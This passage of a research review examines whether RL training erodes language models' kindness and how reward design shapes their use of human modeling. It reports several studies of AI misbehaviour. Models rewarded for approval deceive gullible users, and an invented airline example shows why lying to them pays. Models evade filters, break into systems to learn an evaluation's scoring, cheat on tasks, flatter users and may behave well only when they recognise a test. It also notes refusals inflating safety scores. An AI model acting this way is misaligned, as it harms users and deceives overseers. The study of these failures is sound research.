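The documents' large advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions. Both models' scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, so the instructions didn't steadily reduce compassion. The documents also contained about 5.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about compassion, compared with 0.2 million in the answers, so their initial advantage may come from the amount of text rather than its format.

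Models trained on the documents about animals also scored higher on a 15-question test of compassion toward humans than models trained on documents about urban density, a topic with similar politics. The difference remained after supervised training on ordinary instructions. Humans never appeared in the animal documents, so the models seem to have learned something wider than concern for animals. If compassion for animals and compassion for people share circuitry, training that damages one could damage the other, but a 15-question test can't establish that they do.

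### Values learned in pretraining

Values might last longer if a model learns them earlier and from more text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

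The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by documents | Other situations |
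|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing bad ones did. All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This weakened the influence of the earlier documents but left most of it in place. With a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. That gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training, although the prompts used before and after differed.

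This looks much more durable than the compassion in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment. They suggest the order of training as a reason, because their models could already follow instructions before they were trained on the documents. But Seawell and colleagues started from a base model and still saw a large loss after supervised helpfulness training. The amount of data may also matter. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about compassion. But quantity can't fully explain the difference either. After post-training, a model trained on only 500 million such tokens, at the very end of base training, made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for one trained on them throughout.

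The well-behaved model got slightly worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples used in post-training, which dealt mostly with dangerous or toxic requests and not with deception or power-seeking. A disposition that later training neither rewards nor punishes may therefore fade a little, roughly as the slow-wear version of the toy model predicts.

Their experiment leaves the central question open. Its post-training included no RL that samples new answers and scores them, so the experiment can't show how these values would hold up during a long RL run on math or code. The values also concern what an AI should do with power, which is fairly different from kindness. The documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed its scores on the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness.

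### Rewarding good conduct directly

A developer can reward a disposition directly instead of hoping that it survives training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5 percent of a standard RL mix with conversations that tested 15 traits in 12 domains, including health, law, education and engineering. For comparison, they trained a second model on the standard mix alone for the same amount of computing time.

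The traits include truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, planning for what could go wrong, and protecting the weaker party when one person has power over another. One trait, *situational attunement*, is close to human modeling because it means the model "correctly reads the user's real state and constraints" and gives help the user can act on immediately. A language model wrote the conversations from a description of a trait and a domain, along with criteria for a good answer.

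Jagadeesh and colleagues illustrate truthfulness with a user who is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease, can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier and asks whether it exists. A good answer must retract the claim plainly, avoid inventing another citation and separate the evidence on Crohn's from the evidence on a related disease. In an engineering example, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require new software on robots that are mostly busy. A good answer tries something other than a software update first and states what risk remains.

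In each case, a different answer might briefly make the user happier. The blogger would like the study to be real, and the person in the warehouse wants to please the director. These criteria score how well the answer serves the user, so understanding what users want helps the model only if it also tells them what they need to know.

On held-out conversations covering seven of the traits, the trained model scored 60.7 percent and the standard model 40.6. Situational attunement wasn't one of the seven, so the comparison doesn't show whether the training made the model better at reading users. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered topics including deception, cheating on tasks, health advice and mental health. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

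The most useful results for the present question come from varying the conversations and the reward separately.

| What replaced 5 percent of the standard data | What the reward scored | Result compared with the standard mix |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in all 12 domains | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests |
| Conversations in every domain except health and science | Beneficial traits | Better on tests of health and mental-health advice |
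| Health conversations only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests |
| Conversations in all 12 domains | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on any of 10 representative tests |

Training a model on health conversations alone changed its behavior in unrelated areas. When it faced programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent. It also deceived less in its reasoning. Earlier experiments found that narrow training on insecure code can make a model misbehave broadly, and this looks like the same effect in the opposite direction.

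The last row of the table matters most. The prompts were the same as in the first row, so the model had the same opportunities to read users and respond to them. Rewarding general helpfulness produced no measurable gains, whereas rewarding beneficial traits significantly improved results on 7 of the same 10 tests. Training on conversations about people was therefore not enough to produce these gains. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, changing the prompts mattered more than changing the reward, but they measured how well a model chats, which a reward model provides plenty of signal for learning.

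This result is also more favorable to helpfulness training than the compassion experiment's result. A generic helpfulness reward on 5 percent of the data produced no improvement and no significant harm. The standard mix may already have contained plenty of similar training, in which case another 5 percent would make little difference. OpenAI's paper doesn't break that mix down by task, so we can't tell from it how much math, code or chat contributed to the baseline's behavior.

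For the same reason, the gains don't show that the new reward protected existing traits. A model that ends up more honest than the baseline may have learned honesty from the new reward, or it may have kept honesty that the baseline lost during training on the standard mix. Comparing these results with the model's scores before RL would distinguish the two.

### How much of the gain is refusal?

A model can look more honest or more caring by declining to answer. Across the alignment tests, the standard model refused 13.2 percent of requests and the model trained on beneficial traits refused 23.9 percent. The refusal rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chats, and from 7 to 40 percent in a test of unhealthy emotional reliance on the model.

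Refusing a request can be a way of avoiding the person, though it is sometimes right, for example when a lonely user asks a chatbot to replace all human company. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on requests both had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Truthfulness rose from 37.7 to 54.4 percent, avoiding deception when using tools from 5.0 to 12.2, and one of the mental-health scores from 46.9 to 52.3.

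Not every kind of honesty improved in this way. On the requests the model answered, its score went from 61.3 to 61.0 percent on a test of deception in its reasoning, and from 54.9 to 55.1 percent on a test of scheming. Any overall gain on those tests probably came from the model refusing more often, which may be the right response to some of the test situations. The trained model still deceived in 67.8 percent of the tool-use tests, down from 91.3 percent.

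The model may have learned to recognize tests and behave well during them. It did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations built from real use of OpenAI's products, but its average gain on the 16 was only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 over all 53 evaluations. The 16 are harder to recognize as tests, so they probably give a better idea of what users would notice.

### Does good conduct last?

The OpenAI researchers tried to undo the training in two ways. They first prompted both models to act as a bad medical adviser. On five health and mental-health tests, the standard model's average score fell from 39.5 to 14.4 percent, and the other model's fell from 45.5 to 33.6 percent. A prompt describing a good medical adviser raised both models' scores by about 9 points. The training had therefore made the model more resistant to harmful instructions without making it ignore instructions in general.

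They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The model trained on beneficial traits lost 31 points on a standard health test, almost as many as the comparison model, which lost 35. Outside health, it declined much less. It lost 7 points on a set of questions about alignment, where the comparison model lost 46, and 8 points on a test of general misalignment, where the comparison model lost 36.

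In this second experiment, however, the comparison model was from before RL, not the one trained on the standard mix. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a large amount of RL of any kind might make a model's existing conduct harder to change. That would help preserve kind habits the model had before RL, but also any dishonest habit it picked up during training. The obvious next experiment is to run the same test on the standard-mix model, which would settle whether RL in general explains the result.

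Pretraining documents apparently don't give models this kind of resistance. Tice and colleagues found that their well-behaved models were no less prone to broad misbehavior after narrow harmful training. The models being compared differ greatly in size and training, but the contrast fits the idea that rewarding a disposition in many situations fixes it more firmly than describing it does.

Neither test reproduces the threat that Byrnes and Bostock worry about, which is a very long run of rewarded problem solving after a model has learned to behave well. Training on bad advice works directly against that good disposition. Training on math and code would mostly not target it, but might last a thousand times as many steps.

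### Approval as a reward

RL can also reward a model for reading people and using what it learns against them. Rewarding approval is the oldest example. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models by RL, using positive feedback from simulated users as the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When the task was helping users with bookings, some learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it hadn't.

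Even when only 2 percent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. This takes fairly skilled modeling of people. The behavior is also hard to catch, because a reviewer who samples a few conversations will mostly see good ones.

An invented example shows why the reward produces this. Suppose the airline's system is down, and the agent can either admit it or pretend that the flight is booked. Every customer gives an honest answer half marks. Two customers in a hundred believe the false confirmation and give full marks, while the rest see through it and give zero. An agent that always admits the problem earns 0.50, and one that always lies earns 0.02. An agent that can tell which customers will believe it earns

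$$0.98 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 1 = 0.51$$

Human modeling adds only 0.01 to the average score in this task, and all of that gain comes from knowing which customers to lie to. As with rare social tasks in a large training mix, the pressure is still strong on the prompts where human modeling matters. With a gullible customer, a lie scores twice as much as the truth.

To reduce manipulation, Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using other language models to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, leading to subtler manipulation. A model can learn to predict how a filter will judge a conversation, as it can with any other grader.

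The users in that experiment were simulated, but training on real users' approval has caused problems too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Paid raters also favor agreement to some extent. Seawell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred.

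### Customers, voters and followers

Competition adds pressure because the model has to please an audience more than a rival does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained them on the ones the audiences preferred. Like RL, this makes high-scoring outputs more likely, though it isn't RL in the strict sense. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message, which trains human modeling very directly.

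As the models got better at winning sales, votes and engagement, they also became more deceptive. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. In the simulated elections, a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On social media, 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation, though the starting level may have been low. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

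These tasks seem to be among the worst for keeping a model kind, although the simple version of the protection argument implies that they should be among the best, because understanding people is very useful in all of them. A salesperson needs to know what worries a hesitant customer, but the sale counts the same whether the salesperson addresses the worry or exploits it.

Two things limit the conclusion. First, simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real ones, in which case deception earns more reward in training than it would in a market where customers complain and return goods. Second, if the reward were sales minus returns, the model would earn more by using the same skill to match people with products they'll still want next week, because customers who feel cheated send things back.

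### Warmth and accuracy

Attention to feelings can harm someone even without deception. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to reply more warmly. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks where accuracy matters, such as medical questions and questions about conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

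That last detail suggests that the models detected the sadness and became less truthful in response. If a customer writes that her father has died and that she's sure the airline refunds tickets in such cases, a warm model may understand how she feels but leave her worse off by agreeing with her when the fare rules don't allow a refund.

Other researchers dispute how far warmth itself is to blame. The training method may also contribute, because supervised training on warm replies teaches a style without rewarding the model for staying accurate. Huan and colleagues found that supervised training on worked math solutions also damaged abilities unrelated to the new style.

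The OpenAI experiment is also relevant here. It rewarded truthfulness and the protection of vulnerable people together, and the resulting model improved on both truthfulness and mental-health advice. It scored 76.2 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 percent for the standard model. The researchers didn't train for a warm tone, so this isn't a direct refutation, but it makes a general conflict between caring for users and being right seem unlikely. A conflict between *sounding* caring and being right is more plausible, because raters who like a sympathetic tone often like false reassurance too.

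Emotional-support training like that used with EIBench falls somewhere between these cases, because false comfort can also make a simulated person feel better. Pleasing someone and helping them differ most in the boundary scenarios, which were also the hardest in EIBench.

### Which rewards make a model's understanding serve the person?

In these experiments, the models' understanding of people benefited the user when the score depended on something the user's immediate reaction couldn't change. The criteria for the blogger's question are the clearest example. Knowing that the blogger hopes the study is real helps the model break the bad news well, but pretending the study is real can't earn it a higher score.

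When the reward came from a person's reaction, such as a thumbs-up, purchase, vote or share, models used their understanding of people to raise their score. That reward doesn't depend on whether the person benefits, and misleading people is often easier than helping them. Reward models trained on general preferences are less extreme, because people do prefer correct and useful answers when they can recognize them. Problems arise when they can't, as with the rater who doesn't know the fare rules.

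A developer can check a proposed reward by asking whether the score would change if the customer later learned everything the agent knew. τ-bench's database check would give the same score, because the booking is either right or wrong. A satisfaction rating at the end of the chat might change a lot. The database check makes deception about the booking pointless, but it doesn't reward kindness.

We therefore can't predict much from the share of social tasks in the training mix without knowing how the developer scores them. Scoring 5 percent of conversations for beneficial conduct improved a model's behavior well outside those conversations. Scoring the same 5 percent for general helpfulness did not, and models rewarded for approval learned to pick out the few users they could deceive. A direct test of whether using an understanding of people protects kindness would add a run to OpenAI's comparison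 that scores the same conversations on approval, and would measure theory of mind as well as honesty and care in every model. If all the runs preserved the models' understanding of people but only some preserved their kindness, using that understanding would not be what protects kindness.

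## Released models: what they were trained on and how they read people

Released models went through longer RL than any of these experimental models, on many kinds of task at once. Some developers publish part of what that training contained, and researchers have tested how the finished models interpret people.

### What developers disclose

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released model from the Chinese company Xiaomi and reports 320,000 RL tasks for agents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains their training methods at length but gives no task counts. The last column of the table uses the earlier rough estimates of human modeling.

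| RL tasks | MiMo-V2-Flash | DeepSeek-V4 | Likely value of human modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Used, number undisclosed | Used, number undisclosed | Zero |
| Coding | 120,000 agent tasks, others undisclosed | Used, number undisclosed | Near zero |
| Web search | 150,000 | Undisclosed | Zero if the question is complete |
| General tool use | 50,000 | Undisclosed | Near zero without a user |
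| Tool use with simulated users | None described | Undisclosed | Low to moderate |
| Open-ended requests | Used, number undisclosed | Used, number undisclosed | Moderate |

Nearly half of MiMo's agent tasks are web searches, and a program writes the questions. It starts from one fact, follows a chain of related facts and obscures some details. Each question is hard to look up but has one checkable answer, so the agent doesn't have to work out what anyone meant, as it would with the ambiguous questions that Deng and colleagues wrote. The tool-use tasks require the agent to infer hidden states, but of a software system rather than a person.

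On this reading, almost all of the 320,000 tasks have a value of human modeling near zero. Xiaomi would have needed to add only about 17,000 conversations like the flight change for such tasks to make up 5 percent of the total. It may well have used more, since it also trained on an unstated number of open-ended requests. Task counts are only a crude guide to each kind of task's share of training, because one attempt at fixing a program can take hundreds of steps while a chat reply is a single message.

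MiMo still does well with simulated customers, scoring 80.3 on τ²-Bench after already reaching 75.9 before the last stage of training. A model can evidently reach that level without much RL practice on customers, which fits the low estimate for customer service tasks scored by a database check.

For open-ended requests, both developers have a language model score replies against written criteria. DeepSeek also uses the model being trained as its own judge, improving its judging and answering together. That model has less need to predict a separate judge's preferences, because the judge's preferences are in its own weights. But it will also give a good score to a flattering reply that it misjudges as good.

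Coding tasks that involve no users may still train a model to think about its evaluators. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation. It concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to work out how the evaluation was scored.

Closed laboratories generally say less about their RL data. Neither OpenAI's paper on beneficial traits nor the paper by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic breaks that data down by task.

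### Separate teachers for separate skills

DeepSeek and Xiaomi now make several copies of a model, train each by RL in one domain, and then train a single student model to imitate all of these teachers. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this method largely avoids the performance loss that often comes from mixing tasks in a single RL run. This suggests that interference between tasks is a practical problem for developers of large models.

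The method is *on-policy distillation*. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher for that domain rates each token $y_t$ by how much more likely the teacher was to write it. In MiMo's version, the advantage is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that each model gives to the token. DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one the student chose.

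Distillation weakens one premise of the worry that training erodes kindness. A friendly remark doesn't affect the reward when only the answer is checked, but distillation scores every word against the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher trained on conversations opens a reply kindly 75 percent of the time and the student does so 50 percent of the time. A kind opening then gets an advantage of 0.41 and a curt one gets −0.69, although no reward ever scored kindness. If the teacher kept its kindness, distillation directly trains the student to keep it too.

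The protection depends on which teacher supervises which prompt. On math and coding prompts, the student learns to write like the math and coding teachers, including any changes long RL has made to their manner. A model trained this way could be considerate in conversation but indifferent to a tired programmer who asks it to fix a bug.

MiMo's scores suggest that distillation doesn't preserve every skill. Ten of the 12 scores that Xiaomi reports rose during this stage, but creative writing had the largest fall, from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the best available teacher for it was an earlier version of the student. A fall of about four points on one benchmark could be noise, but creative writing is also one of the listed skills where answers are hardest to check.

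### Comparing finished models

If social skill came with skill at math and code, the models that are best at math and code should also be best with people. In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 15 models' responses to invented social scenes. In one, Alex has just raised money for his company and meets his friend Jamie, whose department is shrinking. The model has to say what the characters think and feel and then respond as Alex. At least three annotators judged each pair of responses without knowing which models had written them.

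Some models did much worse here than others they match on science, coding and agent benchmarks. GLM-5, for example, scored well below Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is largely independent of problem solving and doesn't emerge automatically from training on problems. Their ranking supports only a weaker version of this conclusion, because smaller models took the bottom places, so general ability does seem to matter. Another caveat is that a Qwen model wrote the scenes and a different Qwen model came second.

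The annotators' comments are more informative than the ranking. Six of the ten most common themes were about what the models did, such as failing to calm a conflict or follow through, and fewer were about misreading feelings. The models often understood a situation and then handled it badly, which training that only maintains understanding wouldn't fix.

A ranking of this kind can't isolate the effect of the training mix. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from different companies and differ in pretraining text, in how their developers trained them to be safe and pleasant, and probably in size. Any of these differences could explain a gap in social skill. Comparing a reasoning model with an older chat model from the same company is little better, because the company has usually changed the data and the safety training too. Even a developer's full list of RL tasks wouldn't solve this, because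 there would still be only one finished model for each list.

### Switching thinking on and off

Many recent models can answer either immediately or after writing out their reasoning, which is usually called *thinking*. Both modes use the same weights, so comparing them shows how thinking affects the answers but doesn't show the effect of RL training.

Two of the nine models in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* allow this comparison. The table gives their percentage scores on three theory-of-mind tests.

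| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| ToMATO | 70.5 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| ToMBench | 67.4 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 |

Thinking raised scores on ToMBench and lowered them on ToMATO. On HiToM, it raised the larger model's score and lowered the smaller one's. The HiToM score of OpenAI's o3 also fell as reasoning effort increased, from 83.8 percent at the lowest setting to 69.3 percent at the highest.

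Some of the harm may come from a limit on output length. Wherever the setting was adjustable, the researchers allowed at most 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so some of them may have been cut off. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent. This could mean that too much thinking does harm, but the score would also rise if the model had been reaching the limit before it answered.

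*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* is more favorable to reasoning models, but its comparisons also make it hard to separate causes. Claude was the only model tested whose thinking the researchers could turn off entirely. For the rest, they compared different models, and they warn that these comparisons aren't perfectly controlled.

### When "some" stops meaning "not all"

A customer who writes "some of my bags have arrived" almost certainly means that others haven't, although the sentence would also be literally true if they all had. To conclude that a bag is missing, the agent has to reason about the customer, who would have written "all" if every bag had arrived.

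In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in 40 open reasoning models and seven closed ones. One test item gives the sentence "Some boys play" and asks whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. Answering yes counts as the *pragmatic* reading, and answering no counts as the *literal* one. They ran each open model with thinking and again with little or no thinking, and measured the change in how often it chose the pragmatic reading.

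Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models interpret "some" or "or" significantly more literally. Qwen3-32B gave the pragmatic reading of "some" 51.3 percentage points less often with thinking, and GPT-5 gave it 20.6 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. Four open models became less literal, as did both DeepSeek-V4 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more pragmatic when it answered yes or no but slightly more literal when it chose among three options.

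Thinking made the models worse mostly at interpreting words that also have a strict meaning in logic. It helped Qwen3-8B with other hints, raising its score by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and 10.7 points on figurative language. An indirect answer is one like "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?", where the listener has to work out from the context that the answer is no.

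The researchers also cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and asked for an answer. It chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 35.8 percent of the time with no reasoning, 52.0 percent after 128 tokens, and 1.1 percent after it finished reasoning. In two thirds of cases, it gave the pragmatic reading at some early point and the literal one at the end. So the model can draw the pragmatic inference but then rejects it, apparently because it checks what the sentence strictly implies. Counting only final answers would make this change in how the model uses the ability look like a loss of the ability.

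*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) found a similar pattern in advice. Four models first rated which of ten values, such as benevolence and security, should guide advice on a dilemma. They then advised the user, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. A judge model scored how well the advice matched the stated values on a scale from 0 to 1, where random labels scored about 0.30. Reasoning before advising lowered the score for three of the models, including GPT-4o (from 0.453 to 0.415), and raised it for Gemini 3 Flash (from 0.477 to 0.498). These effects are small, and the judge agreed only moderately well with human annotators, but they don't support the hope that more reasoning makes a model act on the values it states. The reasoning came from a prompt, so this result isn't evidence about RL either.

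### Informing someone or being kind

Kindness and honesty can pull in different directions when a friend asks about a cake that tastes awful. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, inferred how language models weigh the two, using a model of polite speech that psychologists had already fitted to people. It assumes that a speaker chooses an utterance $u$ about a cake of true quality $s$ with probability

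$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\,]\big)$$

$U_{\text{inf}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true quality. $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the number of stars, from one to five, that the listener will expect the cake to have earned, so it is higher when the listener feels better. $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the speaker conveys the balance of honesty and kindness they want to project. That balance is $\phi$, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The three $\omega$ values are the weights on these goals, and $\alpha$ is how reliably the speaker picks the best option.

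An example with invented figures shows how the weights work, with the third goal left out and $\alpha$ set to 1. A speaker can call a one-star cake "terrible" or "not amazing". A listener who hears "terrible" gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.3 stars. After "not amazing", the probability of one star is 0.3 and the listener expects 2.4 stars. A speaker with weights of 0.7 on informing and 0.3 on kindness says "terrible" 59 percent of the time. With the weights reversed, the speaker says "not amazing" 62 percent of the time.

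Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same scenes shown to people, recorded which of eight phrases each model chose, and calculated the weights on goals such as informing and kindness that best explained the choices. In their summary of the results, *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and Qian (2025) report that reasoning models projected more concern for informing than for kindness. The Claude and OpenAI reasoning models also put more weight on informing than their non-reasoning counterparts did. When a prompt told the models to make the person feel good, they shifted further than people do given the same instruction, into a pattern that resembles flattery. The change was sharpest between no reasoning and a little reasoning.

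Of the three companies' models, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the same model with and without reasoning. OpenAI's comparison was between GPT-4o and o4-mini, which differ in training and probably in size. $U_{\text{soc}}$ is also a narrow measure of kindness. A speaker scores well on it by making the baker think the cake is better than it is, just as a rater might prefer a false promise about a refund. A language model that puts more weight on informing may therefore be less kind, or it may only flatter less.

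In the second half of the work, the researchers followed Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which could already follow instructions, through further training. They trained each model on each of two preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO, for eight combinations. In general, the largest changes in the weights came within the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasizes following instructions and truthfulness, led to more weight on informing than training on the other dataset, which emphasizes helpfulness and harmlessness. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method.

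That might mean that values from pretraining persist, as Tice and colleagues found for models trained on text about well-behaved AIs. However, Qwen and Llama had both already been through their companies' post-training, which may be the source of the persistent difference. All eight runs also trained on preferences, so they show that a model's balance between candor and kindness can change quickly when the reward depends on it, but not what happens to that balance during a long run on math.

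### One model at several stages of training

Kou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the RL tasks by testing OLMo-3. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases copies from many points in training. They measured how each copy read "some" and "or" without thinking, which they call its default reading, and whether it understood indirect answers. The table gives the results as percentages. The first four rows follow the main reasoning model through its training stages, and the last four are separate RL runs from the base model on different tasks.

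| OLMo-3 version | "Some" read as "not all" | "Or" read as "not both" | Indirect answers understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.6 | 74.7 | 67.0 |
| After supervised training on reasoning | 39.7 | 50.5 | 76.8 |
| After preference training | 53.8 | 48.5 | 75.1 |
| After RL | 32.1 | 42.4 | 74.7 |
| Base model, then RL on math | 78.2 | 77.8 | 67.7 |
| Base model, then RL on following instructions | 89.7 | 83.8 | 70.5 |
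| Base model, then RL on general tasks | 78.2 | 73.7 | 66.0 |
| Base model, then RL on a mixture | 94.9 | 82.8 | 68.8 |

RL on math alone did not change the default reading of "some", even though proofs use the word literally, to mean "at least one". This fits the controlled experiments, in which math training did little harm to other abilities. In the main model, the literal default appeared with supervised training on worked reasoning, and Kou and colleagues place the change at that stage.

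RL seems to have added to it, though. During the main model's RL stage, the share of pragmatic readings of "some" fell from 53.8 percent to 47.4 after 100 steps, 41.0 after 500 and 32.1 at the end. It also fell during RL in the older OLMo-2, from 37.2 to 24.4 percent. It did not fall during RL in Tülu-3, another open model, where preference training had already lowered it to 14.1 percent. The effect of RL apparently depends on what the model learned beforehand, so a result from a base model may not carry over to a model that has already learned to write out long reasoning.

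Before RL, thinking made OLMo-3's reading of "some" 32.1 points more literal. After RL, the model was more literal even without thinking, and the difference between the two modes was only 2.6 points. Anyone who tested only the finished model would miss this change and conclude that thinking hardly affects how it reads the word.

The last four rows compare different training mixes applied to the same starting model, which no comparison of finished commercial models does. RL on the mixture made the model read "some" more pragmatically than RL on math did, by 16.7 points, and RL on following instructions had a similar effect. Following an instruction well requires some idea of what the person giving it meant, so we would expect this difference if models learn to model people when it helps with the task. But the evidence is thin. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 26 sentences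 with "some", each tried three times, so a single sentence can change the score by nearly 4 points. The mixture's lead was only 5 points for "or" and about 1 point for indirect answers.
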